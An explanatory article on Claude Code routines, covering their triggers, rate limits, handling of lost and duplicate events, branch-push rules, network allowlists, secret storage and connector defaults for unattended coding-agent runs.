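# Claude Code routines and unattended coding agents

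## What routines are and how they came about

A routine is a saved configuration of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that starts work in the cloud when a trigger fires. The trigger can be a schedule, a call from another program, or a GitHub event, and no developer needs to be present. Each routine holds a prompt, one or more code repositories, and a set of connectors, which link the user's Claude account to outside services such as Slack or the issue tracker Linear. One execution of a routine is called a run. The run's transcript and the environment it works in make up its session, which the user can open during or after the run.

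Anthropic released routines on April 14, 2026. Developers had already been running Claude Code unattended, but it took more effort. Other products added similar features later that year.

### A coding agent and its surroundings

A language model on its own only produces text. A coding agent adds software that lets the model take actions. The model outputs a request for an action, known as a tool call, and the software carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a developer who types "fix the failing tests." Claude Code runs the test suite, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant source files, edits them, and runs the tests again. A longer job can chain dozens of actions. Nobody writes the sequence in advance, because each action depends on the results of earlier ones. Claude Code can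 also run any command that the user could run from the same terminal.

The work happens in a repository, which holds a project's code and the history of its changes. Developers usually make a change on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main code alone. They then open a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main code, and colleagues can review the change before it is merged. Continuous integration (CI) builds the project and runs its tests automatically when code changes.

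Two older mechanisms, cron and webhooks, determine when automated work starts. Cron is the standard Unix scheduler. A line beginning `0 2 * * *` makes a computer run a command at two every morning. A webhook is an HTTP message that one service sends another when something happens, such as someone opening a pull request.

### What the developer does in an attended session

In an attended session, a developer types a request into a terminal or editor and stays while Claude Code works on it. The developer does four jobs during the session, and in an unattended run each of them must be done another way or left undone.

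In the Manual setting, Claude Code shows the developer a permission prompt before it edits a file or runs a shell command, and waits for an answer. Other settings require fewer approvals, and a developer can also permanently allow particular commands, such as `npm test`.

The developer can interrupt Claude Code by pressing Esc, which cancels the tool call in progress. If the developer types a correction instead, Claude Code reads it as soon as the current tool calls finish and adjusts before its next step. Pressing Esc twice lets the developer return to an earlier state, because Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it. The snapshots cover only files, so the developer has to stop an unwanted change to a remote database or a live deployment before it happens.

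The developer notices when something goes wrong, such as a command hanging, a login expiring, or the agent misreading the request and working on the wrong module. Claude Code has no particular feature for this. The developer catches these problems by watching the screen and knowing roughly what should be on it.

Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide by Delba de Oliveira and Michael Segner, describes a developer asking Claude Code for a "like" button. Claude Code reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns a version that it judges to be working. The developer then checks the result by hand and writes the next prompt.

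The first of these jobs had already shrunk by late 2026. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode, in which a separate model, called a classifier, allows or blocks most actions without asking anyone. A developer at the keyboard may therefore approve few actions, but still does the other three jobs and is there to answer any questions that come up.

De Oliveira and Segner's guide lists what a developer can hand off as agents work for longer stretches: first the check, then the stop condition, then the trigger, and finally the prompt itself, in work that proceeds "with no human in real time." Of the four jobs, the guide covers judging the result well, through written checks and a second model that tests whether the agent has met its goal. A cap such as "stop after 5 tries" partly covers interrupting. The guide addresses approval only by advising developers to use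 auto mode so that a routine does not stop to ask. For noticing failure, it recommends running the loop and observing where it stalls or overreaches, which requires a person to watch.

### Automation before routines

Tessl (2026) observed in a company blog post that, until April 2026, most use of Claude Code depended on a session that a developer started and followed. But developers could already run it unattended with the command `claude -p`, which takes a prompt, goes through the same loop without an interactive display, prints the result and exits. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation called this headless mode. A developer could schedule the command with cron to run a coding agent every night.

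Anthropic's examples for `claude -p` include a script that feeds in the latest code changes and asks for a list of typos, and a command that runs a test suite and fixes whatever fails. `claude -p` returns an exit code of zero on success and nonzero on failure, so a surrounding script can react. When nobody is there to ask, Claude Code refuses any action that would have needed a permission prompt, unless the developer has connected a program that answers permission requests. Developers therefore name the permitted tools beforehand or pick a more permissive setting.

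The other common route was GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, which can run Claude Code in a CI pipeline on a schedule or after a repository event. Developers don't need to keep their own machine running, but they still have to write a workflow file and manage credentials.

Anthropic had also begun to host the scheduling itself a few weeks before the launch. On March 23, 2026, Claude Code Digest (2026), a log of changes to the product's documentation, noted a new `/schedule` command that set up recurring work on Anthropic's cloud. Anthropic's pages for this early version suggest using it to review open pull requests each morning or audit a project's dependencies every week. Users could also start a task by hand, but the only automatic trigger the pages describe is a schedule.

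### The launch and the change of name

On April 14, Anthropic turned its existing `/schedule` tasks into routines and added API calls and GitHub events as triggers (*Introducing routines in Claude Code*, 2026). It released the feature as a research preview, so its behavior and limits might change.

Anthropic wrote that developers were already automating parts of their work with Claude Code but had to manage the cron jobs, infrastructure and extra tooling themselves. Routines were meant to take over that work. One sample prompt asks Claude Code to take the top bug from Linear every night at 2 a.m., attempt a fix and open a draft pull request. In another example, a monitoring service calls the routine when an alert fires, and a draft fix is ready before the on-call engineer opens the page. A third routine ports each change merged into a Python library to its Go counterpart. Pro subscribers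 could start 5 runs a day, Max subscribers 15, and Team and Enterprise subscribers 25, with more available for extra payment.

Anthropic's *Automate work with routines*, documentation from that spring, describes suitable jobs as "unattended, repeatable, and tied to a clear outcome" and states that a run has no approval prompts. In many of its examples, the run produces a draft or a comment for someone to review. In others, the output takes effect, or at least influences a decision, before anyone reviews the agent's work. The backlog maintenance routine applies labels and assigns issues to people directly. The deployment-checking routine runs after each production deployment and posts a go or no-go verdict to the release channel before the deployment window closes.

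Anthropic used the name "routine" for about half a year. Its list of releases still used "routine" on October 27, 2026, referred to a "Scheduled tasks page" on October 30, and had settled on "cloud scheduled task" by November 3. The new name is close to what the feature was called in March. The old one still appears in the web address, the API, and a `/routines` command that does the same as `/schedule`. "Routine" is arguably less confusing, since a routine with only an API or GitHub trigger has no schedule. In November the feature was still a research preview, but Anthropic no longer stated categorically that runs never prompt. New runs normally began in auto mode, and some situations could make a run stop and wait for a person.

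### Routines and the two local alternatives

Claude Code has two other schedulers, and both run on the user's own computer. A desktop scheduled task starts a new session at set times from the Claude desktop app. The `/loop` command repeats a prompt inside an open session. For example, `/loop 5m check the deploy` checks a deployment every five minutes. The comparison below draws on *Run prompts on a schedule* and Anthropic's later pages on each feature.

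| | Routine | Desktop scheduled task | `/loop` |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Where it runs | Anthropic's cloud by default; an organization can use its own servers | The user's computer | The user's computer |
| What must stay on | Nothing on the user's side | The computer, awake, with the desktop app open | The computer, with the session still running |
| Local files | Not available; each run makes a fresh copy of the repository from GitHub | Available, including uncommitted changes | Available |
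| Shortest interval | One hour | One minute | One minute |
| How long a recurring job lasts | Until the user turns it off | Until the user turns it off | Seven days |

The rows about power and files show a tradeoff. A routine doesn't run on the developer's laptop, so it works even when the laptop is closed, but it has no access to anything the developer hasn't pushed to GitHub. A desktop task can use the working folder as it stands, including half-finished edits, but it misses its scheduled time if the computer is asleep. When the computer wakes, Anthropic's desktop app makes up the most recent missed run and discards older ones, so a job scheduled for nine in the morning may run at eleven at night.

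The three also differ in how much supervision they assume. `/loop` runs within a conversation that the developer probably has open, and Anthropic ends recurring loops after a week to limit how long a forgotten one can run. A desktop task has its own permission setting, and if it hits a permission prompt, it stalls until someone finds the session and answers. Both can run unattended, but only routines are designed on the assumption that nobody is watching.

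### How commentators described the change

The trade press mostly compared routines to cron jobs. eWeek's *Anthropic Debuts ‘Repeatable Routines’ in Major Claude Code Automation Update* likened them to cron jobs and GitHub Actions that follow an AI prompt instead of a fixed script. That comparison is fair, but eWeek overstated the benefits when it told developers they no longer need to worry about a script failing silently overnight. Cloud hosting prevents runs from being missed because a laptop was asleep, but it doesn't guarantee that a run that ended normally did what the prompt asked.

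Mitch Ashley, who heads the software lifecycle engineering practice at the analyst firm Futurum Group, thought routines were more than cron jobs. The new triggers, he said, "remove supervised sessions entirely," so agents can act on repositories without anyone's approval at the time. Control has to come earlier, through the choice of repositories and connectors and the rules about which branches the agent may write to. Afterward, the record of the agent's decisions serves as the audit trail.

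"Entirely" is a little strong, because a user can open a run's session to watch it live or take over the conversation. But this supervision is optional, and few people will do it at 2 a.m. Ashley's description of approvals matched Anthropic's documentation from that April.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Claude Code gets automated ‘routines’ and a desktop makeover* (2026) took nearly the opposite view, presenting routines as a way to automate tasks without autonomous AI agents. It described an agent as an ongoing process that maintains its state, and a routine as something that starts, acts and stops. SiliconANGLE preferred to call routines "dynamic cron jobs," but it also offered the label "short-lived, trigger-driven AI agents," which largely abandons its distinction between routines and agents.

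How much the two accounts disagree depends on what autonomy means. A routine has little autonomy in the sense of persistence, since a run ordinarily begins with a new session and a new copy of the code, but it has a great deal in the sense of choosing actions without asking, because each run is a full Claude Code session going through the usual loop. The second meaning is the relevant one for the watching developer's four jobs. Somebody can read a fixed script before scheduling it with cron and know which commands it contains. They can't tell from a routine's prompt which commands it will run, so Ashley's framing is the better guide.

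VentureBeat focused more on the developer's changing role, from writing code alone to directing several agents at once, and described routines as a "set and forget" option. Its reviewer had trouble finding the feature and learned about `/schedule` only after asking Claude and consulting the documentation. After that, a routine could be working in under two minutes. The review provides good evidence about how easy routines are to set up, but none about how well they run unattended.

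Developers' first reactions were mixed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Routines for Claude Code Automation*, which surveyed posts on X. Mike Darlington, a lead engineer, called the release "massive" and looked forward to triggering Claude Code straight from monitoring dashboards. Others wanted Anthropic to fix declining model quality, downtime and tight usage quotas before adding features. InfoQ gives little evidence for this second group, since the one user it quotes as an example, Katie Keith, was pleased with routines. Keith's complaint was about the scheduler in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, which could then run only on the user's own machine.

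### Similar products in 2026

Anthropic later changed that too, and Cowork's scheduled tasks now run remotely, although individual subscribers can keep tasks on their own computers if they created them there before October 6, 2026. For companies that build their own agents on its platform, Anthropic had added cron schedules to a hosting service called Managed Agents on June 9, according to Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026). The retailer Rakuten was using them to turn spreadsheets into weekly and monthly reports. Microsoft, a rival, added a preview feature called Automations to its code editor VS Code, which Nolan Carrow tried out in *VS Code Agents Can Now Work While You're Away* (October 3, 2026). An automation saves a prompt and a schedule much as a routine does, but it needs a computer that is awake, so it is closer to Claude Code's desktop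 tasks. It also has a more cautious default, starting with manual permissions, so if the agent needs approval for a command and nobody is there, the session waits.

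## How a run starts: schedules, API calls and GitHub events

A developer who starts Claude Code by hand has usually decided that the job is worth doing now and that nobody else is already doing it. A trigger only starts the run, so those decisions have to come from the routine's configuration, its prompt, or something the team builds around it.

A routine can have several triggers. Anthropic gives the example of a review routine that runs every night, whenever a deploy script calls it, and on each new pull request. Users can also start a run with the "Run now" button, which is handy for testing a prompt.

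Whichever trigger starts the run, Anthropic's service normally opens a new session, copies the selected repositories into it and gives Claude the saved prompt as its task. *Claude Code Routines*, a set of notes by a user named Sébastien, records that before version 2.1.213 of Claude Code, the prompt arrived as an untrusted background notification, and Claude could refuse to act on it. Claude now treats the prompt as its task, but not as a live message from the user, so nothing in the prompt counts as consent to a particular action during the run.

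### Schedules

The web form offers hourly, daily, weekday and weekly presets. For any other schedule, the user writes a cron expression, whose five fields give the minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week. For example, `0 */2 * * *` starts a run every two hours. Anthropic rejects any expression that would start runs less than an hour apart.

Presets use the user's local time, but a plain cron expression uses UTC. `0 9 * * 1-5` means 9 a.m. UTC on weekdays, which is 1 a.m. in California in winter and 2 a.m. in summer. If the field already begins with a `CRON_TZ=` prefix, the hours are in that prefix's time zone.

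A run scheduled exactly on the hour can start several minutes late, so Anthropic suggests choosing 9:07 over 9:00 if the timing matters. In April, Anthropic attributed the delay to "stagger" and wrote that the offset is the same each time for a given routine. The purpose is presumably to keep everyone's nine o'clock jobs from starting together. The delay hardly matters for a nightly cleanup, but it could matter for a check that has to finish before a deployment window closes. In that case, it makes more sense for the deploy script to start the run through the API.

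A schedule can also run once. The user can type `/schedule in 2 weeks, open a cleanup PR that removes the feature flag`, and Claude works out the date and confirms it before saving. After the run, the routine turns itself off until someone gives it a new date. This suits work that a developer would otherwise put in a calendar and forget. The prompt has to make sense on its own, because by the time it runs, the code may have changed and the conversation that led to the request will be gone.

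### API calls

An API trigger gives a routine its own web address ending in `/fire` and a bearer token, a secret string that works for whoever holds it. Another program starts a run by sending the address an HTTP POST request with the token in a header. Anthropic shows the token only once, so the user has to copy it immediately to where the calling program stores its secrets. Generating a new token cancels the old one.

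According to Anthropic's *Trigger a routine through the API*, the token can only start that one routine. It can't access other routines or account data, or read the results of the runs it starts.

The request may include a `text` field of up to 65,536 characters with context for that particular run, such as an alert, a failing log line or a set of code changes. Anthropic's service passes the field along as plain text without parsing it, and ignores any field with a different name. If a monitoring tool sends alerts in its own JSON format and nobody maps the alert into `text`, the call can still succeed, but the run starts with no information about what went wrong. The text reaches Claude labelled as untrusted, so the saved prompt has to tell Claude explicitly to act on it.

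A successful call returns an ID and a link for the new session as soon as the session exists, before the work is finished. A deployment pipeline therefore can't use the reply to judge whether the deployment is sound. It also can't use the same token to check the result later, so the prompt has to tell Claude to send the result somewhere else, such as a Slack channel or a comment on a pull request.

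### An error alert, from threshold to draft pull request

Anthropic's alert triage example shows how these parts fit together. Suppose a team's monitoring tool raises an alert when errors in the checkout code pass a threshold. The team saves a routine with the checkout repository, an API trigger, and a prompt for Claude to investigate the alert described in the accompanying text. The team then stores the routine's address and token in the monitoring tool.

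At 3 a.m. the errors pass the threshold, and the tool posts the alert to the routine. Anthropic's service checks the token, creates a session and returns the link, which the tool could include in its message to the on-call engineer. Claude gets a fresh copy of the repository and reads the stack trace, the list of function calls that led to the error. It looks for recent commits to the same code, writes a fix on a new branch, and opens a draft pull request that links back to the alert.

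Anthropic's sample message reads "Sentry alert SEN-4521 fired in prod. Stack trace attached," but the request can't carry attachments. Either the monitoring tool has to put the stack trace in `text`, or Claude needs some other way to fetch it from the monitoring service. Claude also starts from the repository's default branch unless the prompt names another starting point, and production may be running an older release. If the alert includes the deployed commit and the prompt tells Claude to start there, Claude will at least read the code that failed.

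An engineer reading the alerts would recognize five in ten minutes from one broken database as a single incident. A monitoring tool that sends all five makes five separate API calls, and the team may wake up to five draft pull requests for the same problem.

### GitHub events and filters

A GitHub trigger requires the Claude GitHub App, which the user must install on the repository so that webhooks reach Anthropic. The web form prompts the user to install the app if it is missing, but someone who adds the trigger from the command line has to install the app first. Running `/web-setup` is not enough, because it lets Claude clone the repository but doesn't turn on webhooks. A user who stops there could have a routine that runs on a schedule but never responds to GitHub events.

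Only two categories of GitHub event can start a run: pull requests and releases. Pull request events include opening, closing, labeling or updating a pull request. The user can pick a single action or subscribe to a whole category. Anthropic had planned to support more categories. A copy of its launch documentation on news.jamesst.one lists 18, including pushes, new issues, comments and completed CI jobs. Within about ten days Anthropic had cut the list to two, and *Claude Code Routines* listed the same two in October.

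As a result, a failed test suite can't start a routine through a GitHub trigger. In its API reference, Anthropic suggests working around this with a GitHub Actions step that runs only after a failure and posts the workflow's name and run number to the routine's address. This requires a workflow file and a stored secret, which a GitHub trigger doesn't need.

Filters limit which pull requests start a run. They can check the author, title, description, labels, source branch, target branch, and whether the pull request is a draft or already merged. A run starts only if every condition is met. One of Anthropic's examples sends a pull request to a security-minded reviewer if it targets `main` and its source branch name contains `auth-provider`. That filter checks the branch name, not the files changed, so it would not send the reviewer a change to the login code on a branch called `quick-fix`.

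Another example starts a run only if a pull request has the label `needs-backport`. A maintainer has to apply the label, so a person still decides which changes start a run but doesn't have to be present while it happens. Of all the documented setups, this one is the closest to a developer starting a session by hand.

The regular expression operator tests the whole field, so `hotfix` matches only a title that is exactly that word. A user who wants to match any title mentioning a hotfix has to write `.*hotfix.*` or use the "contains" operator. If a mistake in the pattern prevents a match, the routine doesn't run and the user gets no error.

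A trigger can also match too many events. If a routine runs on every pull request action and also applies labels, each label it applies could trigger another run. Anthropic's documentation describes no guard against such a loop. Subscribing to a single action, such as the opening of a pull request, avoids it.

### Two quick updates to one pull request

Each matching GitHub event starts a separate session. Anthropic had promised in its launch post that Claude would open one session per pull request and receive later comments and CI failures in that session. The launch documentation already contradicted this, and in November Anthropic still stated that it doesn't reuse sessions across events. Anyone who planned around the launch post would have expected Claude to have its earlier review comments in context.

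If a developer pushes a commit to an open pull request at 10:00 and a correction at 10:02, a review routine that responds to updates starts twice. The second session begins while the first is probably still reading, and neither has the other's transcript. When a pull request event starts a run, Claude works from the latest commit on that pull request, provided the pull request belongs to the first repository in the routine's list. The first session therefore likely has the faulty version and may comment on a mistake that has already been corrected. The second may repeat the first session's other findings. If the prompt also asks for fixes, the developer could end up with two branches containing different repairs.

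In an attended session, the developer would have typed "wait, I'm pushing a fix," and Claude would have adjusted. The two unattended sessions can share information only through GitHub. The prompt can tell Claude to read the existing comments and look for newer commits before posting. This should work well when the runs are ten minutes apart, but it works less well when they are two minutes apart, because both sessions can check before either has posted. Anthropic's code review example runs only when someone opens a pull request, which avoids most duplicates but leaves every later commit unreviewed.

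### Limits on runs

An hourly routine needs 24 runs a day. At launch, only the Team and Enterprise plans, capped at 25 runs a day, allowed that without extra payment. One-off runs didn't count toward the cap. Anthropic's July documentation still listed a daily cap, but by October *Claude Code Routines* found only hourly limits, which the table below summarizes.

| How the run starts | Hourly limit | What happens above it |
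| :- | :- | :- |
| Schedule, including one-off runs | 100 per account | The run waits |
| API call | 30 per routine, 100 per account | The caller gets an error and a time to try again |
| "Run now" button | 30 per routine, shared with API calls; 100 per account | The action fails |
| GitHub event | Separate caps per routine and per account | Anthropic drops the event |

For the GitHub caps, Anthropic's earlier documentation referred users to the routines page in their own account.

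The hourly limits allow far more work but give less protection against a faulty trigger. A monitoring tool that calls a routine every minute could start 30 runs in the first hour, more than a Team subscriber's daily allowance at launch, and 720 in a day. The account's general usage limit would probably stop the runs sooner, but it would also stop the developer's own sessions, which draw on the same subscription.

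For unattended work, what happens above the limit matters more than the limit itself. A scheduled run is delayed but still happens. A failed API call returns an error code and a retry interval, so the program can try again. Anthropic drops GitHub events above the limit and doesn't process them after the hour ends, which leaves nothing to retry. Bursts are common on GitHub, where a bot that updates dependencies can open dozens of pull requests within minutes. Some of them might miss the team's automated review, and nothing on the pull requests would show which ones.

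### Lost, repeated and competing events

An event can also be lost before it reaches Anthropic's service. According to GitHub's *Handling failed webhook deliveries*, GitHub treats a delivery as failed if the receiving server is down or takes more than ten seconds to respond, and doesn't resend it automatically. The webhook's owner can resend a failed delivery by hand or with a script, and GitHub's *Redelivering webhooks* sets a three-day limit. But the webhook for routines belongs to Anthropic's app, so a routine's owner presumably can't resend the delivery. GitHub's records also might not help with an event that Anthropic received and then dropped, since the delivery itself may have succeeded.

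A simple remedy is to run the same routine on a nightly schedule as well, with a prompt to review any open pull request that has no review yet. The nightly run then picks up whatever the GitHub trigger missed. Anthropic's example of a review routine with several triggers could serve this purpose, although Anthropic presents it as a convenience rather than a safeguard.

With API calls, the more likely problem is a duplicate run. Many programs resend a request if they get no reply. If the first request got through and only the reply was lost, the second request starts another run. Web services often prevent this with an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller repeats on each attempt so that the server can recognize a request it has already handled. Anthropic states that its endpoint has no such key and that a caller that retries will create several sessions. It also advises callers to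 retry after a server error, so callers that follow this advice will occasionally start duplicate runs.

### The event inbox

Anthropic's guide *Building always-on agents* (William Hu, November 13, 2026) describes a design that deals with these problems, though it is for companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's platform rather than for routines. Hu calls it "tempting" to have each source of events call the agent directly, but warns that two events arriving together can then start competing runs and that a crash can lose an event. A monitoring tool that posts straight to a routine's address calls the agent directly in this way.

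Hu recommends an event inbox, which in its simplest version has a handler, a durable list and a worker. The handler, usually a web address, only receives each event and writes it to the list, usually a database table. The worker, a program running in the background, reads the list and starts the agent. The inbox also records each event's status and can discard duplicates.

In the checkout example, the handler would record the 3 a.m. alert immediately. If the worker crashed a second later, the alert would still be in the table, marked as unfinished, when the worker restarted. Four more alerts about the same database could be recognized as repeats, provided the team chose an identifier that stays the same throughout an incident rather than changing with each message. Because a single worker takes events off the list, it can hold one back while another is in progress.

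Anthropic documents only part of this for routines. Scheduled runs above the hourly limit wait, which implies a queue. Anthropic says it does not deduplicate API calls and does not store GitHub events that exceed the cap. It does not document whether the service recognizes a GitHub delivery that arrives twice, or whether an accepted event survives a crash before the session opens. It also does not document whether a run waits for the previous run of the same routine, so if an hourly routine takes ninety minutes, its runs might overlap. The service may handle these cases properly, but a team that depends on it would have to test them.

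A team can also store events in its own inbox table and have a worker call the routine's API trigger. If the team sets up its own webhook, the inbox can take GitHub events too, which avoids both the short list of supported events and the loss of events above the GitHub cap. When the API limit is reached, events stay in the table until the next hour. The team then has to maintain a database and a background service, the sort of infrastructure Anthropic launched routines to replace. This isn't worth the trouble for a weekly documentation check, because the next run can cover what the last one missed. It's easier to justify for alerts, where a missing run means nobody has started on the problem.

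Even then, the inbox can't guarantee exactly one run per event. If the worker crashes after calling the routine but before saving the session ID, it can't tell on restart whether the run began, because the token doesn't let it check. It must either call again and risk a duplicate or move on and risk losing the event. A duplicate does less harm than a lost event when the result is a draft pull request, but maybe not when the routine posts messages to customers. The worker also can't directly tell when a run has ended, because Anthropic's reply comes at the start. To keep runs from overlapping, the prompt has to tell Claude to mark the event as finished as its last step, and the worker needs a time limit on waiting in case Claude stops early or skips that step.

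## What a run can reach: code, network, secrets and accounts

In an attended session, a developer can refuse a far-reaching command when it comes up, but the owner of a routine has to rule out most such commands in advance by limiting what its runs can access. According to Anthropic, that access depends on the repositories, the cloud environment with its network access and stored values, and the connectors. Anthropic advises users to limit each one to what the task needs. The setup form's defaults are broader than that, especially for connectors, so a user who clicks through it quickly will probably give a routine more access than it needs.

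Settings also stay the same on every run until someone edits them, while a person can decide case by case. A developer might let Claude push to a branch at ten o'clock and refuse the same push at eleven because a release has started.

### The machine and the repositories

On Anthropic's cloud, each new session gets its own virtual machine, a simulated computer running Ubuntu Linux with roughly 16 GB of memory, 30 GB of disk and common programming tools. A run can't read the SSH keys, browser logins or unrelated projects that a session on the developer's laptop might find. If Claude deletes the wrong folder, it deletes only a copy. Mistakes inside the machine therefore do little harm, and the more serious ones reach outside it through a push, a web request or a connector.

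According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*, a cloud session can access any repository that the connected GitHub account can see, even if the user has restricted the Claude GitHub App to certain repositories. *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web*, a post on the developer blog of the Japanese IT company Classmethod, describes a test in which the author restricted the app to four repositories and could still start sessions on others.

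Anthropic's design reduces the risk that someone who stole Claude's access could reach every repository. Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub credentials encrypted on its own servers and never copies them to the virtual machine. A proxy between the machine and GitHub adds the credentials to each request and refuses API requests for any repository that the user hasn't attached to the session. The selection in the form therefore restricts each run, but the user can select any repository that GitHub's own permissions allow. To keep routines away from a repository altogether, an organization has to remove the connected account's access to it.

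Each repository also adds configuration to a run. In a routine with one repository, Claude Code loads the skills and hooks committed there (a hook is a script that runs at a set point in the session), and the repository can declare extra tool servers in `.mcp.json`. Anyone who can merge to the default branch can therefore change what later runs do or which tools they have, and can widen the access the owner set when creating the routine, without opening its settings.

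### Which branches a run can push to

In April 2026, Anthropic by default let routines push only to branches whose names began with `claude/`. Anthropic said this was to stop routines from accidentally modifying protected or long-lived branches. To let Claude push elsewhere, a user had to turn on "Allow unrestricted branch pushes" for that repository. Anthropic still documented both the limit and the setting in July.

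By November the documentation no longer mentioned the switch, and the prefix had become a default. Claude pushes to a `claude/` branch unless the prompt directs it to another. Anthropic now tells users who want a firm limit to set one on GitHub with branch protection rules or rulesets. These can, for example, block direct pushes to `main` and require a pull request.

In late July, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* described a GitHub proxy that accepted pushes only to the session's current working branch. Anthropic had removed this restriction by November, when it stated that the proxy "doesn't limit which branches a push can update." The proxy still rejects branch deletions and tag pushes, so a run can add commits to a release branch but can't delete the branch through the proxy.

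Suppose a developer wrote a routine in April with a prompt that ends "update the changelog and get it onto main." At that time the push to `main` would have failed, and the developer would have found an unmerged `claude/` branch. In November the same prompt could count as a direction to push to `main`, even though the developer hasn't edited anything. The change would then reach `main` without review unless the classifier in auto mode or a GitHub rule blocked the push.

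A Substack guide also titled *Claude Code Routines* is out of date in the same way. It says that with the switch off, routines "cannot clobber main," which was correct under the April rule but is no longer guaranteed.

With the old switch, a user who wanted Claude to update one documentation branch had to open every branch in the repository. Under the new arrangement, GitHub's rules can protect `main` and the release branches while leaving the others open, and they apply to people and other tools as well as to Claude. A team that already had strict rules probably lost very little from the change.

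Users who had never thought about branches lost protection that Anthropic used to provide by default. They now have to set up a rule in GitHub and check that it applies to them. A run pushes with the GitHub access that its owner connected, so a rule the owner can bypass doesn't stop the run. Developers who administer their own repositories often keep the ability to bypass rules for emergencies, so they may have protected `main` from every colleague but left it open to an unattended routine. They can close the gap by giving up the bypass, which makes emergency fixes slower, or by running the routine from a separate bot account.

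### Network access and the default allowlist

Each environment has a network level that controls which outside servers the commands in a session can contact. By November there were three.

| Level | What commands can contact |
| :- | :- |
| None | Nothing through the session's own network |
| Limited | Domains the user lists, plus the default allowlist if "Allow package managers" is checked |
| Full | Any domain |

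A new environment defaults to Limited with the box checked, which Anthropic previously called Trusted. Claude can then download a project's dependencies and run its tests without further setup. Requests to servers outside the list fail with an error.

The "package managers" checkbox also allows code hosts, container registries and the main cloud providers. Its default allowlist has well over a hundred entries, and some cover every address under a domain, such as `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.googleapis.com`. Anyone can rent storage at Amazon or Google, so a program in the session could download from or upload to a stranger's account while contacting only addresses on the list. The allowlist stops a run from contacting an arbitrary website, but it is much weaker at keeping code or data inside the machine.

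Some traffic bypasses the allowlist at every access level. GitHub requests use their own proxy, and connector requests travel through Anthropic's servers. A routine with network access set to None can therefore still post to Slack if it has the Slack connector. Claude Code also keeps its connection to Anthropic's API, and Anthropic warns that this may allow data to leave the machine.

OpenAI chose a stricter default for its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a cloud task has full internet access while its setup script installs the project's dependencies, then loses it before the agent starts. OpenAI cites risks including stolen code and secrets. Claude Code applies the environment's network level to both the setup script and the run, so package installations fail at None. Installing at Limited and then switching to None probably won't help, because Anthropic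 rebuilds the saved setup whenever the allowed hosts change. A user who needs packages during setup has to leave the same registries open during the run.

An environment can serve several routines and sessions the user starts by hand. If a developer adds a domain for one job, every other job in that environment can reach it too. In an Anthropic-hosted environment, even sessions already in progress follow the new setting within about a minute. It is better to give a routine with unusual needs its own environment.

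### Environment variables and network secrets

Many jobs need a password or an API key, a string that identifies the caller to an outside service. In April, Anthropic suggested supplying these as environment variables, which are named values that programs can read while they run. In a cloud session, any command Claude runs can read them, and so can anyone else who uses the environment.

Anthropic's advice on where to store secrets was inconsistent for a while. In July, it still described environment variables as the place for "API keys, tokens, or other secrets" in routines. That same month, it told users of cloud environments not to put credentials there, because there was no dedicated store for secrets. Routines run in those environments, so both instructions applied to them. If a routine needed a key for an outside service and had no connector for it, the owner had little choice about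 where to put the key.

By November, Anthropic had added network secrets, which solve most of this problem. The user stores the key with a list of hosts it is for, such as `api.example.com`. Claude sends requests to those hosts without the key, and Anthropic's proxy adds it after each request leaves the virtual machine. Claude can't print the key in a log, commit it to a branch or paste it into a message, because the key is never on the machine. Claude can still do whatever the key permits, such as deleting customer records.

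Storing a network secret usually also lets sessions reach the secret's hosts, even if the environment's network level would otherwise block them. The secret applies to every session in that environment, whoever started it, until someone deletes it. Network secrets aren't available in environments that an organization hosts on its own servers.

GitHub access works similarly by default, through the proxy that adds the user's credentials. Setting a variable named `GH_TOKEN` removes this protection, because Anthropic passes the value unchanged to the machine, where any command can read it.

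### The vaults in Managed Agents

Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosting service for companies' own agents, got a similar protection earlier. It already stored credentials in vaults. When Anthropic added cron schedules in June 2026, it also extended the vaults to keys that programs read from environment variables, according to Tech Times. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* says "the agent never sees your key."

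Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains that the variable in the agent's machine contains a placeholder instead of the real key. A command-line tool puts the placeholder in its request, and Anthropic swaps in the real key as the request leaves, provided the destination is on the key's list of allowed hosts.

A vault can swap the placeholder for the real key in a request's headers, its body, or both, and it does both by default. Swapping in the body can expose the key. Suppose an agent with a Notion key writes a Notion page describing its own setup and includes the placeholder in the text. The text travels in the body of a request to Notion, which is an allowed host, so the vault would put the real key into the page, where every reader could see it. If the developer limits the swap to headers, the page contains only the useless placeholder. Most services read the key from a header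 anyway, and Anthropic describes the header-only setting as the narrower configuration.

The placeholder also fails with some tools. A program that checks the key's format when it starts may reject it. Some services, including Amazon's, require the caller to compute a signature from the key, and one computed from the placeholder is invalid. Anthropic's promise is also weaker when a program uses a stored secret to request a temporary token, because the token comes back to the machine in readable form. The agent never sees the original key, but it could see a token that does the same job for an hour. Anthropic recommends making that exchange outside the agent and storing only the resulting token in the vault.

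Vaults and network secrets differ mainly in that a vault belongs to one end user, while a network secret belongs to an environment and is available to everything that runs in it. A developer attaches a vault when a session starts, so the same agent can serve different users with each user's own keys. For a routine, the closest equivalent to a vault is an environment that no other job uses. Neither design stops an agent from misusing a service it has permission to use, as Tech Times also pointed out. OpenAI uses the same combination of placeholder and proxy for its hosted agents, so this seems to be becoming the usual way to give an agent a key.

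### Connectors

A new routine includes every connector on the user's account by default. If someone once linked Google Drive to ask Claude about a spreadsheet, a routine they create to fix failing tests will also include Drive unless they remove it.

Anthropic lets Claude write through an included connector as well as read, usually without asking anyone first. Including every connector is therefore the wrong default for safety, because an unnecessary one may go unnoticed until Claude uses it. The default is convenient, since a routine that needs Slack already has it. A missing connector would make an unattended run fail with nobody there to add it, but someone would discover the problem the first time they tested the routine.

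A routine can't use tool servers that a developer has added only to Claude Code on a laptop, because their settings are stored on that machine. The developer has to add the servers to the account or the repository first.

### Acting as the owner

A routine belongs to one person's account, and anything it does through GitHub or a connector appears under that person's name. Its commits and pull requests carry the owner's username, and its Slack messages come from the owner's Slack account.

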